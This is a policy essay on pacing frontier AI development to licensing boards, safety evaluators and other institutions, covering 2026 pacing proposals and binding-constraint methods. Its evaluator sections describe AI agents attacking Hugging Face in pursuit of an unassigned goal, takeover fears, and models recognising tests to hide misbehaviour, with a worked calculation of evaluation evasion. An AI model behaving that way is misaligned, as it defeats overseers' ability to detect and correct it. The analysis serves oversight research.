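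The Indian example also shows why bypassing a gatekeeper isn't always harmful. A chatbot leaves a patient worse off if it replaces a more reliable doctor, but it may help a patient who would otherwise have guessed or reused an old prescription. A slow board can increase the danger by driving people to unsupervised tools. If a supervised AI can renew a prescription in minutes for $4, as Doctronic's did at launch, fewer people have a reason to look elsewhere.

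### When a slow board should affect the pace

In the harm model, a gatekeeper that nobody can bypass has a *c*ᵢ close to zero. As more people bypass it, *c*ᵢ rises roughly in proportion to their number and to how much worse off AI makes them. This rise could justify slowing AI, but only if a newer model causes the harm.

This condition mostly fails for medical and legal advice, which today's chatbots already give. A limit on frontier models would leave those chatbots in use and, as with GPT-4o, could delay better ones. States could protect people more directly by setting standards for chatbots that give health advice, such as a requirement to refer someone in danger to a human, and by fining companies whose products pose as licensed professionals. Licensing boards would need new powers for some of this, since many can act only against people who practise without a licence or break its terms.

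Reform is the better answer when the evidence is good and the rules still don't change, as happened with nurse practitioners. TechTarget reports that Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework designed for AI. Utah's staged agreements are a start. A permanent system would license a particular version of a product for particular tasks, require new tests after major changes and give the board a say before launch. The last two would help with what Michelle Mello of Stanford calls "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

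Sometimes a government should neither slow AI nor hurry the board. A trial of a heart drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, and Utah needs more than 250 renewals to detect rare errors. Waiting has drawbacks, but it provides evidence that nobody could get sooner.

A slow licensing board would be a good reason to slow AI if a new model let people do something dangerous that used to require a professional, such as making a toxic drug, and companies could not keep that ability out of the public version. But in that case the main defence would be the controls on chemicals and DNA, and the security agencies would have a stronger claim than the medical board to set the pace.

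## Safety evaluators and the pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing AI mostly to wait for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and evaluators, who test whether a system is dangerous. They did not suggest waiting for legislatures, courts, labour markets or licensing boards. Alignment researchers and evaluators are both protective institutions, because an AI that escapes its developers' control can hurt people whether or not anyone has finished studying it.

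### What the companies proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown how a group of AIs could pursue a goal nobody gave them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

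His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

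Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. According to NDTV Profit, he would prioritize running AI projects more carefully, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and better testing. He mentions time for public deliberation only afterwards, as a further benefit. A year or two is shorter than the 38 months the EU took to pass its AI Act, and far shorter than the decades some workers need to recover from losing a job. In June, Amodei himself compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

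Employees of leading AI companies also called for a slower pace in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, says he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Ball and another commenter, who prefers pacing to a pause but has "no idea" how to measure a speed limit.

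On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- **Testing:** a government agency or licensed third party tests models and can block their release or internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside the companies with employee-like access.
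- **A speed limit:** companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier:** companies cannot train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Press accounts conflict on the speed limit Amodei proposed. NDTV Profit says that his proposal is not a universal 90-day wait, but its article describes the three steps of the September essay, which contained no such wait. The November essay proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used for research that would make future models more capable, which does not by itself delay the model's public release. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod" that keeps the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control. Freedom Bunker's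 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment that exempts safety and security research. It has also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next generation of models from November until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 additional technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards.

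OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits to capability and stay below them until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th piece of a text with *N* pieces, then

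perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity could supply the fixed capability step that a pacing rule needs. But companies train models further after pretraining and connect them to tools and to each other, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Pachocki would therefore use other measurements too.

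On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI can exceed human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that their proposal would require safeguards before AI crosses each successive threshold.

| Proposal | What it limits | When AI may advance |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | The rate of capability growth | As alignment and testing keep up |
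| Amodei, speed limit | Use of new models to improve future ones | After 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei, fifth principle | Training and deployment above set thresholds | When safety and security have improved to match |
| Pachocki | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | When monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds human intelligence | When safeguards for the next threshold exist |

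These proposals amount to a form of the gravest-risk rule. They treat losing control of AI as the gravest risk, so they tie its pace to the people who could prevent that. Other versions of pacing involve more institutions. The economist Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, suggests that the time gained by pacing could also go towards better security around biology laboratories.

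Three of the proposals also improve on the gravest-risk rule as stated earlier. Pachocki's limits, the OpenAI thresholds and Amodei's fifth principle would hold AI at a ceiling until the safeguards had caught up, rather than only matching the speed of alignment research. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit works in much the same way. The waiting period does not, because it normally ends after a fixed time whatever the evaluators have found.

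### What a waiting period would achieve

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the speed limit in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a 90-day wait would add about six months, half the shorter period Amodei hopes for.

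The effect is small because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple calculation shows when a wait would matter more. Suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to the capability of the best model researchers may use. Without a wait, capability then grows exponentially at some rate *k*. With a wait of *W* years, researchers use a model that is *W* years old. If capability grows at a rate *g*, that model is only e^(−*gW*) times as capable as the newest one, so the growth rate satisfies

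*g* = *k* e^(−*gW*).

The table gives the number of months that capability takes to double under different waits.

| No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A 60-day wait barely affects progress that doubles capability every year, but it halves the speed of progress that would double it every month. This supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod, since the wait would slow a runaway loop much more than it would slow today's research. The calculation leaves out human researchers and limits on computing power, so the figures are only illustrative.

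Anthropic exempts safety research from the wait, which also gives alignment researchers two weeks with the new model before other researchers may use it to improve its successor. But the two kinds of research can overlap, since a method for making a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and that the essay mentions no outside check on the 14 days. The blog makes the same complaint about the delay to pretraining, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, which is one of his reasons for wanting a law.

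annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a version that outsiders could check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. It could not use that version internally for anything except safety testing until a set number of days later. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or a task lasts a long time. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. Blocking that too would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

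### How much evaluators can do

The most detailed outside investigation so far took longer than the shortest wait Amodei proposes. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent 12 August to 29 October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff saw internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. METR's best estimate, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

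The investigation illustrates why outside evaluators are useful. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached a threshold it had set for itself, the point at which AI makes two years of research progress possible in one. After METR's investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has since said that it meets the threshold. However, the company removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so other researchers cannot check the 80% estimate.

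METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 78 days. At twice the earlier pace, AI advanced as much in that time as it used to in about five months. A 60-day wait would have ended before the investigation did, and a 90-day wait would have left 12 days to act on the findings.

Few organisations can carry out investigations like this. METR, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart are among the best placed. Three teams that each needed 11 weeks per model could examine about 14 models a year, or just under three for each of five companies. If each company trained four significantly more capable models a year, the 20 investigations would need more than four teams working without a break. Not every model would need such a deep investigation, and METR was studying the pace of research rather than the safety of a single model. But faster AI progress would give the same teams more models to examine.

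More staff would shorten the queue, but evaluators are also running out of adequate tests. METR, like AISI, measures how long a task a model can complete, but uses a 50% success rate where AISI uses 80%. In May 2026, METR said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. AISI had a similar problem with its longest hacking tasks.

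Tests built from longer tasks take longer to make, because a person has to complete each task to time it. For a task of about 160 hours, that takes a working month. The length of tasks that models can handle has been doubling roughly every four months, according to METR figures in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. At that rate, models would go from handling 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in about 13 months. Evaluators therefore have to start building tests for next year's models now, without knowing exactly what those models will be able to do.

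Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may be better at this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

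Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *s* of tests. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in *q*(1 − *s*) of their tests. If *q* is 1% and *s* is 90%, they will see it in 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, they would need about 3,000 tests, compared with about 300 if the model recognised none of them, and no number would be enough if it recognised them all.

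Embedded evaluators could avoid part of this problem by examining how a company trains its models and what the models do in the company's ordinary work. Amodei's plan includes access to training as well as to finished models. Interpretability might eventually help by showing whether a model has recognised a test, but current methods are limited. Alignment research therefore affects how quickly evaluators can work. More evaluators can look for known problems, but they cannot certify that a model is safe if nobody has found a reliable way to tell.

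### Whether institutions already slow AI enough

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and institutions change, and hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new software with particular care. On this view, gatekeepers and ordinary business habits already limit how fast AI is adopted, and therefore how fast it changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict the technology.

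Their argument is persuasive about jobs and medicine, where the evidence on adoption supports it. It is weaker for the harms that the pacing proposals address, which can begin inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so the harm did not depend on other organizations adopting them. AI companies also adopt their own models unusually fast. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software.

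Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits AI research, because some knowledge comes only from slow experiments and real use. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic withheld that part of the analysis. METR's estimate also mainly covers well-specified tasks, on which AI can improve without learning much about the world. It therefore remains unclear how far AI can speed up its own development. Embedded evaluators would help settle this question, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that reduce such uncertainty.

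### Whether the safeguards would be enough

Other critics accept that alignment should set the pace but think it will take much longer than Amodei suggests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the standard of safety that Anthropic wants its rivals to match "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Careful engineering may solve most problems with today's systems, but Mowshowitz doubts it will be enough for superintelligence.

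Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

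Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His fifth principle could still produce the long slowdown that Lifland wants. It would stop AI from crossing a threshold until adequate safeguards exist, so if alignment takes ten years, the delay would last ten years. The practical disagreement is therefore about how strict the thresholds should be and who should set them. If the companies had most influence over them, AI could pass every threshold without being safe. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that the plan gives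 officials great power without explaining who would keep them in check, and that established companies could write rules that shut out competitors.

Some critics doubt that the companies want a slowdown. When Anthropic's researchers suggested one in June, three days after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "cost-free" rhetoric about an option Anthropic did not plan to take. The delay to pretraining suggests that Anthropic will now give something up, but the company released two powerful models on 9 November, and nothing prevents it from ending its voluntary measures.

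### Whether rivals would slow down too

The US government's main objection is that China would catch up. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins" in response to the September essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really thinks frontier AI could end humanity.

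China has its own reason to object, because it would be accepting limits on AI from a rival that openly intended to stay ahead. Amodei would combine slower American development with a ban on exporting advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and would stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The Chinese government has long condemned such controls as an attempt to hold the country back.

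ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. The article estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They train on American models' outputs, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies delayed their releases by six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from the new models, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it, according to the article.

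How long the United States can slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American models. If Chinese companies did not slow down at all, the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use up almost two-thirds of a lead of six and a half months. If they slowed down substantially, the United States might be able to delay for a year and keep its lead. The slowdown of many years that Lifland considers necessary would probably still require an agreement with China.

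## Testing which constraint binds, and relieving it

The pacing proposals of 2026 assume that alignment research and evaluation limit how fast AI can safely advance. Nobody has tested that assumption against the other possible constraints. Comparing the institutions' speeds wouldn't test it, because the best pace may depend on a much faster institution and not at all on the slowest.

### Shadow prices

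Let *m*ᵢ be the fastest pace at which the harm that institution *i* guards against stays tolerable. This ceiling can be far above the institution's adaptation rate. For example, if a government compensates people who lose their jobs, AI can advance much faster than the labour market adapts without doing intolerable harm. The best pace is the largest *r* for which *r* ≤ *m*ᵢ for every institution.

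Each ceiling has a shadow price, λᵢ, which is how much the overall outcome would improve if the ceiling rose by one unit. At the best pace,

λᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *r*) = 0, with λᵢ ≥ 0.

Economists call this complementary slackness. Either AI is advancing right at the institution's ceiling, or raising that ceiling would be worth nothing.

Suppose the labour market adapts at 0.1 steps a year but has a ceiling of 2 because of compensation. A cyber-defence agency adapts at 1 step a year but has a ceiling of only 1.1, because attackers quickly exploit any lag. If these are the only two institutions, the best pace is 1.1. The agency is the binding constraint even though it adapts ten times as fast as the labour market, so doubling the labour market's speed would not change the best pace.

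In the harm model, damage builds up gradually and there are no hard ceilings, so several institutions can have positive shadow prices at once. The shadow price of an outpaced institution's adaptation rate is *c*ᵢ(*r** − *a*ᵢ). In the five-institution example with milder harms, this is 0.49 for the ten-year institution, 0.36 for the eight-year one, 0.15 for the six-year one and zero for the other two. But if outpacing the ten-year institution did only a fiftieth as much harm, its shadow price would fall to 0.014 and the eight-year institution's would rise to 0.60. A small improvement at the slowest institution would then be worth about a fortieth of the same improvement at the next slowest.

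### Growth diagnostics

Development economists have a method for finding binding constraints when nobody can observe shadow prices directly. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco developed it in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005) to explain why similar economic reforms worked in some countries and failed in others. Brazil and El Salvador reformed extensively in the 1990s and still grew slowly from 1998 to 2003. The Dominican Republic made more modest reforms and grew very fast for over a decade.

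Their explanation starts from distortions, such as taxes or badly working markets, that separate what an activity is worth to society from what it is worth to the people doing it. If τⱼ is the size of the distortion in activity *j* and *u* is the average person's welfare, then

d*u*/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σ λᵢ × ∂(*s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/∂τⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the values that society and private individuals place on a little more of activity *i*. The first term is the direct effect, so shrinking the distortion slightly raises welfare at the rate λⱼ. The second term covers side effects on other distorted activities, which can cancel the gain. Cutting a tariff on an imported part, for instance, can encourage overproduction of a finished good that another tariff already protects.

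In cyber defence, too, faster searches for software flaws can backfire where patching is slow. Hausmann and colleagues consider most such interactions too hard to predict, so they recommend reforms whose direct effect is likely to be large.

The biggest distortion may not have the biggest effect. Removing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will barely affect a country's growth if its businesses have few projects worth borrowing for. Similarly, a court may take ten years to settle a question about AI without affecting how fast AI can safely advance.

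Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, so a lack of savings could have explained slow growth in either. In 1998 Brazil's real overnight interest rate was above 30%, and its economy grew when foreign lenders lent more readily and slowed when they pulled back. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries in 2001. When emigrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment hardly changed. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that a lack of savings limited growth in Brazil, while a lack of profitable investments limited it in El Salvador.

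Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, later systematised the method. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists their four tests. A constraint is likely to be binding if:

1. Its shadow price is high.
2. Outcomes change considerably when the constraint tightens or loosens.
3. People try to get around it.
4. Those who depend on it least tend to do best.

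Santos and Hani call the fourth test "camels and hippos" in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. A desert has camels but no hippos because water is scarce, and an economy short of skilled workers will similarly have few industries that need them.

### The tests applied to AI

For AI, the first test is to estimate how much people would gain from a small increase in an institution's capacity. Market prices sometimes help. In the United States, drug companies can buy and sell vouchers that shorten the FDA's target time for reviewing a drug by about four months, often for around $100 million. Faster approval is clearly valuable, but as with any gatekeeper, this is a reason to speed up the FDA rather than slow AI.

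Prices are a worse guide to protective institutions, because many of the people they protect cannot pay for more protection. The possible victims of an engineered pandemic don't bid for better DNA screening, so its market price could be low even if its shadow price were very high. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 additional staff to alignment, security and safeguards suggests the company thinks these are scarce, but it may also reflect pressure from the public and the government.

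The second test requires a change in an institution's capacity for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2024 lapse in NIST's contract for analysing software flaws comes close. If the analysts were a binding constraint, organisations that relied on their database should have patched more slowly after the lapse than those with their own sources of information. A researcher could check this by comparing the two groups before and after the lapse.

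The same approach would not work well for courts. Federal courts in eastern California take almost four times as long to bring a civil case to trial as those in eastern Virginia, but companies sell the same chatbots in both places, so any carelessness that slow courts encourage would affect people in both. Labour markets offer better evidence, because automatic telephone exchanges were more likely to harm new workers during the Great Depression than at other times. This shows that the labour market's capacity matters to workers, but not that it should limit frontier AI.

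The third test is whether people try to get around an institution, and they do for nearly all the candidates. Patients take medical questions to chatbots, American states pass AI laws while Congress debates, and the authors suing Anthropic settled before an appeals court could rule. The test is therefore more useful if it measures how much trouble people take. A factory that buys its own generator pays a lot to avoid the public electricity supply, whereas a patient can consult a chatbot for free.

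The fourth test works best for licensing. AI that drafts doctors' notes generally needs no approval and is already common in American hospitals, whereas AI prescribing has only recently begun in supervised trials. In cyber security, the test can compare Firefox, most copies of which update themselves, with hospitals, which have to schedule each update. The test is of little use for safety evaluators, because every frontier developer depends on reliable ways of testing its models, so there is no independent group for comparison.

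The table combines these tests with the evidence on each institution. The lags come mostly from records. The verdicts are judgements, and the entries on reversibility and substitutes are partly based on judgement.

| Institution | Typical lag | Role | Reversibility of harm | Available substitutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | 1 to 7 years, or weeks in an emergency | Protective | Depends on the harm | State laws, existing law, delegated powers | Do not limit the frontier directly, but can hold up relief for other institutions |
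| Courts | About 3.6 years for a trial and appeal, over 10 for some doctrines | Protective | Money can repair many losses, but not deaths or years in prison | Settlements, insurance, rules for particular uses | Do not bind, except perhaps for tools that make fake evidence |
| Security agencies: cyber | 6 weeks for a typical patch, perhaps a year for a new defence | Protective | Partly reversible; attacks on hospitals can kill | Restricted release, automatic updates, backup systems | Probably bind the release of models with strong hacking abilities |
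| Security agencies: biology | Unknown | Protective | Irreversible, potentially for millions of people | DNA screening, stockpiles, restricted release | May bind the release of models with dangerous biological abilities |
| Labour markets | A decade or more | Protective | Payments can replace income, but not always a career | Wage insurance, help for regions, taxes on automation | Do not bind the frontier if governments compensate workers |
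| Licensing and product approval | 20 months for one state's trial, decades for some national changes | Gatekeeping, and protective where people bypass it | Depends on the use | Supervised trials, standards for health chatbots | Bind the benefits of AI in medicine and law, not the frontier |
| Safety evaluators and alignment researchers | 11 weeks for one detailed investigation, unknown for alignment | Protective | Potentially irreversible | Few; companies' own tests are not independent | Probably bind frontier development |

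The conclusion about licensing is the most secure, because slow approval mostly causes delay. The conclusion about evaluators depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI, which researchers disagree about widely. If the danger is small, better evaluation would bring little benefit. If the danger is large and alignment will take decades, hiring more evaluators will not solve the problem, though they might show that it remains unsolved.

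A backlog alone is weak evidence, because busy institutions often have one. Lippolis describes how the method's authors framed diagnosis in terms of Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with the evidence. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that evaluators are the binding constraint. Suppose also that they would have a backlog 90% of the time if they were, and 50% of the time if they were not. Seeing a backlog raises the probability to

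(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

So it is more likely than not that something else is the limit. Ruling a constraint out can be hard too. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues describe the difficulty of disproving a finance constraint as one of the thorniest findings from more than a decade of practice. Evaluation is probably just as hard to rule out, since one can always argue that another month of testing would have found something.

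Better verdicts would need data on how long each of the six institutions takes to adapt to the same advance in AI capability, and how much harm each extra month of lag causes. Researchers have measured neither, and they also know little about how much adding staff to an institution reduces harm. Santos and Hani stress that a factor is binding only relative to the others, so a study of evaluators alone could not show that they matter most. Governments could collect some of this evidence cheaply by recording when each institution first learned of a new AI capability, when it responded and what went wrong in between.

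### Relieving the constraint

If an institution is the binding constraint, governments can slow AI to suit it or help it go faster. Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management writer, developed a method for factories in which one machine limits the output of the whole plant. His "theory of constraints", which he popularised in the novel *The Goal* (1984), has five focusing steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
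2. Exploit it, by getting as much as possible from its existing capacity.
3. Subordinate everything else to it, so that other machines don't produce more than it can handle.
4. Elevate it, by adding capacity.
5. If it is no longer the constraint, return to the first step, and don't let inertia become the new constraint.

Pacing AI to an institution amounts to Goldratt's third step, which is to subordinate everything else to the constraint. His second step, getting more out of the constraint with existing resources, comes before that because it costs little. For example, NIST's analysts could have processed more software flaws without new staff if they had stopped recalculating severity scores. Similarly, AI companies could put their records in a standard form before evaluators arrive, so that evaluators spend less time asking for data.

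The fourth and fifth steps determine how long a slowdown should last. If three evaluation teams can carry out about 14 investigations a year and the leading companies need 20, two more teams would raise capacity to almost 24. A pacing rule based on the shortage of teams should then end or change, because keeping it would be an example of the inertia Goldratt warned about. The limit might by then be building harder tests, or fixing the problems that evaluators find.

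The Dominican Republic had a similar experience. Hausmann and colleagues argue that the country got around its first constraint with minor reforms, but that its weak institutions became a tighter constraint as the economy grew. A banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. Governments that relieve one constraint on AI should therefore look for the next one before it causes a crisis, although Lippolis doubts that any method can predict which constraints will emerge later.

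He also reports an objection from the economist Francisco Rodriguez, who asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. The objection is right in the harm model, where several institutions have positive shadow prices at once. A government should spend on each until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. Goldratt's approach of tackling one constraint at a time suits a factory with a single bottleneck better than a country with several.

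### How far AI can speed up an institution

AI could help the institutions that struggle to keep up with it, but if it speeds up only part of their work, the rest sets a limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument about computers in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a procedure becomes *s* times faster, the whole procedure becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

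Suppose a procedure takes ten months and AI makes 60% of it ten times faster. Those six months shrink to 0.6, the other four don't change, and the total falls to 4.6 months, so the whole procedure is only about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the procedure would still take four months, so the gain could never exceed 2.5 times.

Once AI has sped up its share, the remaining work matters much more. If the institution also halved the other four months, the total would fall to 2.6 months, 3.8 times faster than at the start. Improving the AI alone could not achieve as much, because those four months would remain.

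The law also suggests that such a gain would be temporary if AI progress keeps accelerating. If the pace of AI kept doubling every year, as METR estimated it roughly had at Anthropic, an institution that became 2.2 times faster would lose that gain relative to AI after about 13 months. This extrapolates from a single company, and progress may not continue to accelerate.

Amdahl's law is about how long one procedure takes, but an institution can run several at once. A second evaluation team doubles the number of models it can examine each year, although each investigation still takes just as long. This helps when models are waiting to be evaluated, but much less when attackers will soon have a new capability and defenders need a single answer quickly.

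Faster decisions by regulators would speed up drug approval only slightly. If a regulator spends one year deliberating out of a total of seven and a half, instant decisions would make the process 1.15 times faster. The rest is mostly trials in people, which AI can't speed up and which may be what keeps people safe.

### Institutions that are slow for a reason

The writer Stewart Brand made a general case for slow institutions in his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. He divided civilisation into six "pace layers", which are, from fastest to slowest, fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Brand writes in *Pace Layering* that "Fast learns, slow remembers", meaning that the fast layers try new things, and the slow ones keep what works and limit the damage from what doesn't.

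Brand's model is a conifer forest. A needle changes within a year, a tree's crown over several years, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries and the whole forest over a thousand years. The fast parts absorb most shocks, which lets the slow parts carry on as usual. Brand thinks a society whose layers all moved at the same speed would lose this resilience. In *Pace Layers Thinking* (Brand and Saffo, 2015), the futurist Paul Saffo calls the friction between layers "constructive turbulence".

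If Brand is right, speeding up a court or a standards committee could destroy what makes it useful. Appeals take years, but they let judges correct each other's mistakes, and the votes that slow down European standards help them win acceptance.

Other delays, such as those caused by NIST's lapsed contract, achieve nothing. A reformer can tell the two kinds apart by working out what an institution would lose if it had less time. A delay may be worth keeping if shortening it would lose evidence, the chance to correct an error or people's consent, but it is waste if shortening it would only mean that a file spent less time in a queue.

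Brand proposes that each layer should operate at its own pace, safely sustained by the slower layers, so his scheme doesn't support slowing AI to the speed of the courts either. But Breunig (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of the AI Ecosystem with Pace Layers*, argues that AI's speed is straining the slower systems on which AI depends. If so, AI companies have reasons of their own to give those systems some time.

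The scheme is weakest on irreversible harm. Slow layers can preserve past lessons and correct errors only if they survive the shock, and Brand notes that a fire or disease can occasionally upset the whole forest. His evidence is also an analogy. When someone at a talk asked about his diagram, he quipped that it was "a data free document". The analogy is a good reason to ask what a slow institution's delays are for, but it can't be used to determine how fast AI should go.

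### One pace or several instruments

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. Suppose that a government wants defenders to have an adaptation buffer of *B** months and displaced workers to keep a share *S** of their income. If the pace of AI is its only instrument, it has to solve

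*B*(*r*) = *B** and *S*(*r*) = *S**

with the single unknown *r*. The same pace would satisfy both equations only by luck. A government that can also pay displaced workers has a second unknown, so it can choose the pace that suits the defenders and then set the payments to suit the workers.

Someone who favours the weakest-link rule could reply that these targets are minimums, and that a slow enough pace might meet all of them at once. That can be true, but the benefits of AI that society wants, such as new medicines and higher incomes, are a target too. A single very slow pace would protect the workers by giving up much of the income that would have paid for their compensation.

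Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion in their model of a technology that can be adopted across the economy and may turn out to be harmful. In each sector, firms can keep an old technology of quality *Q*ₒ or adopt a new one of quality *Q*ₙ. There may be a "disaster", in which people discover that the new technology does great damage. A sector that has adopted it then has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they turned out to harm learning.

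If the new technology works equally well in every sector, the best policy is to adopt it in a given sector once

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *h*η[*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

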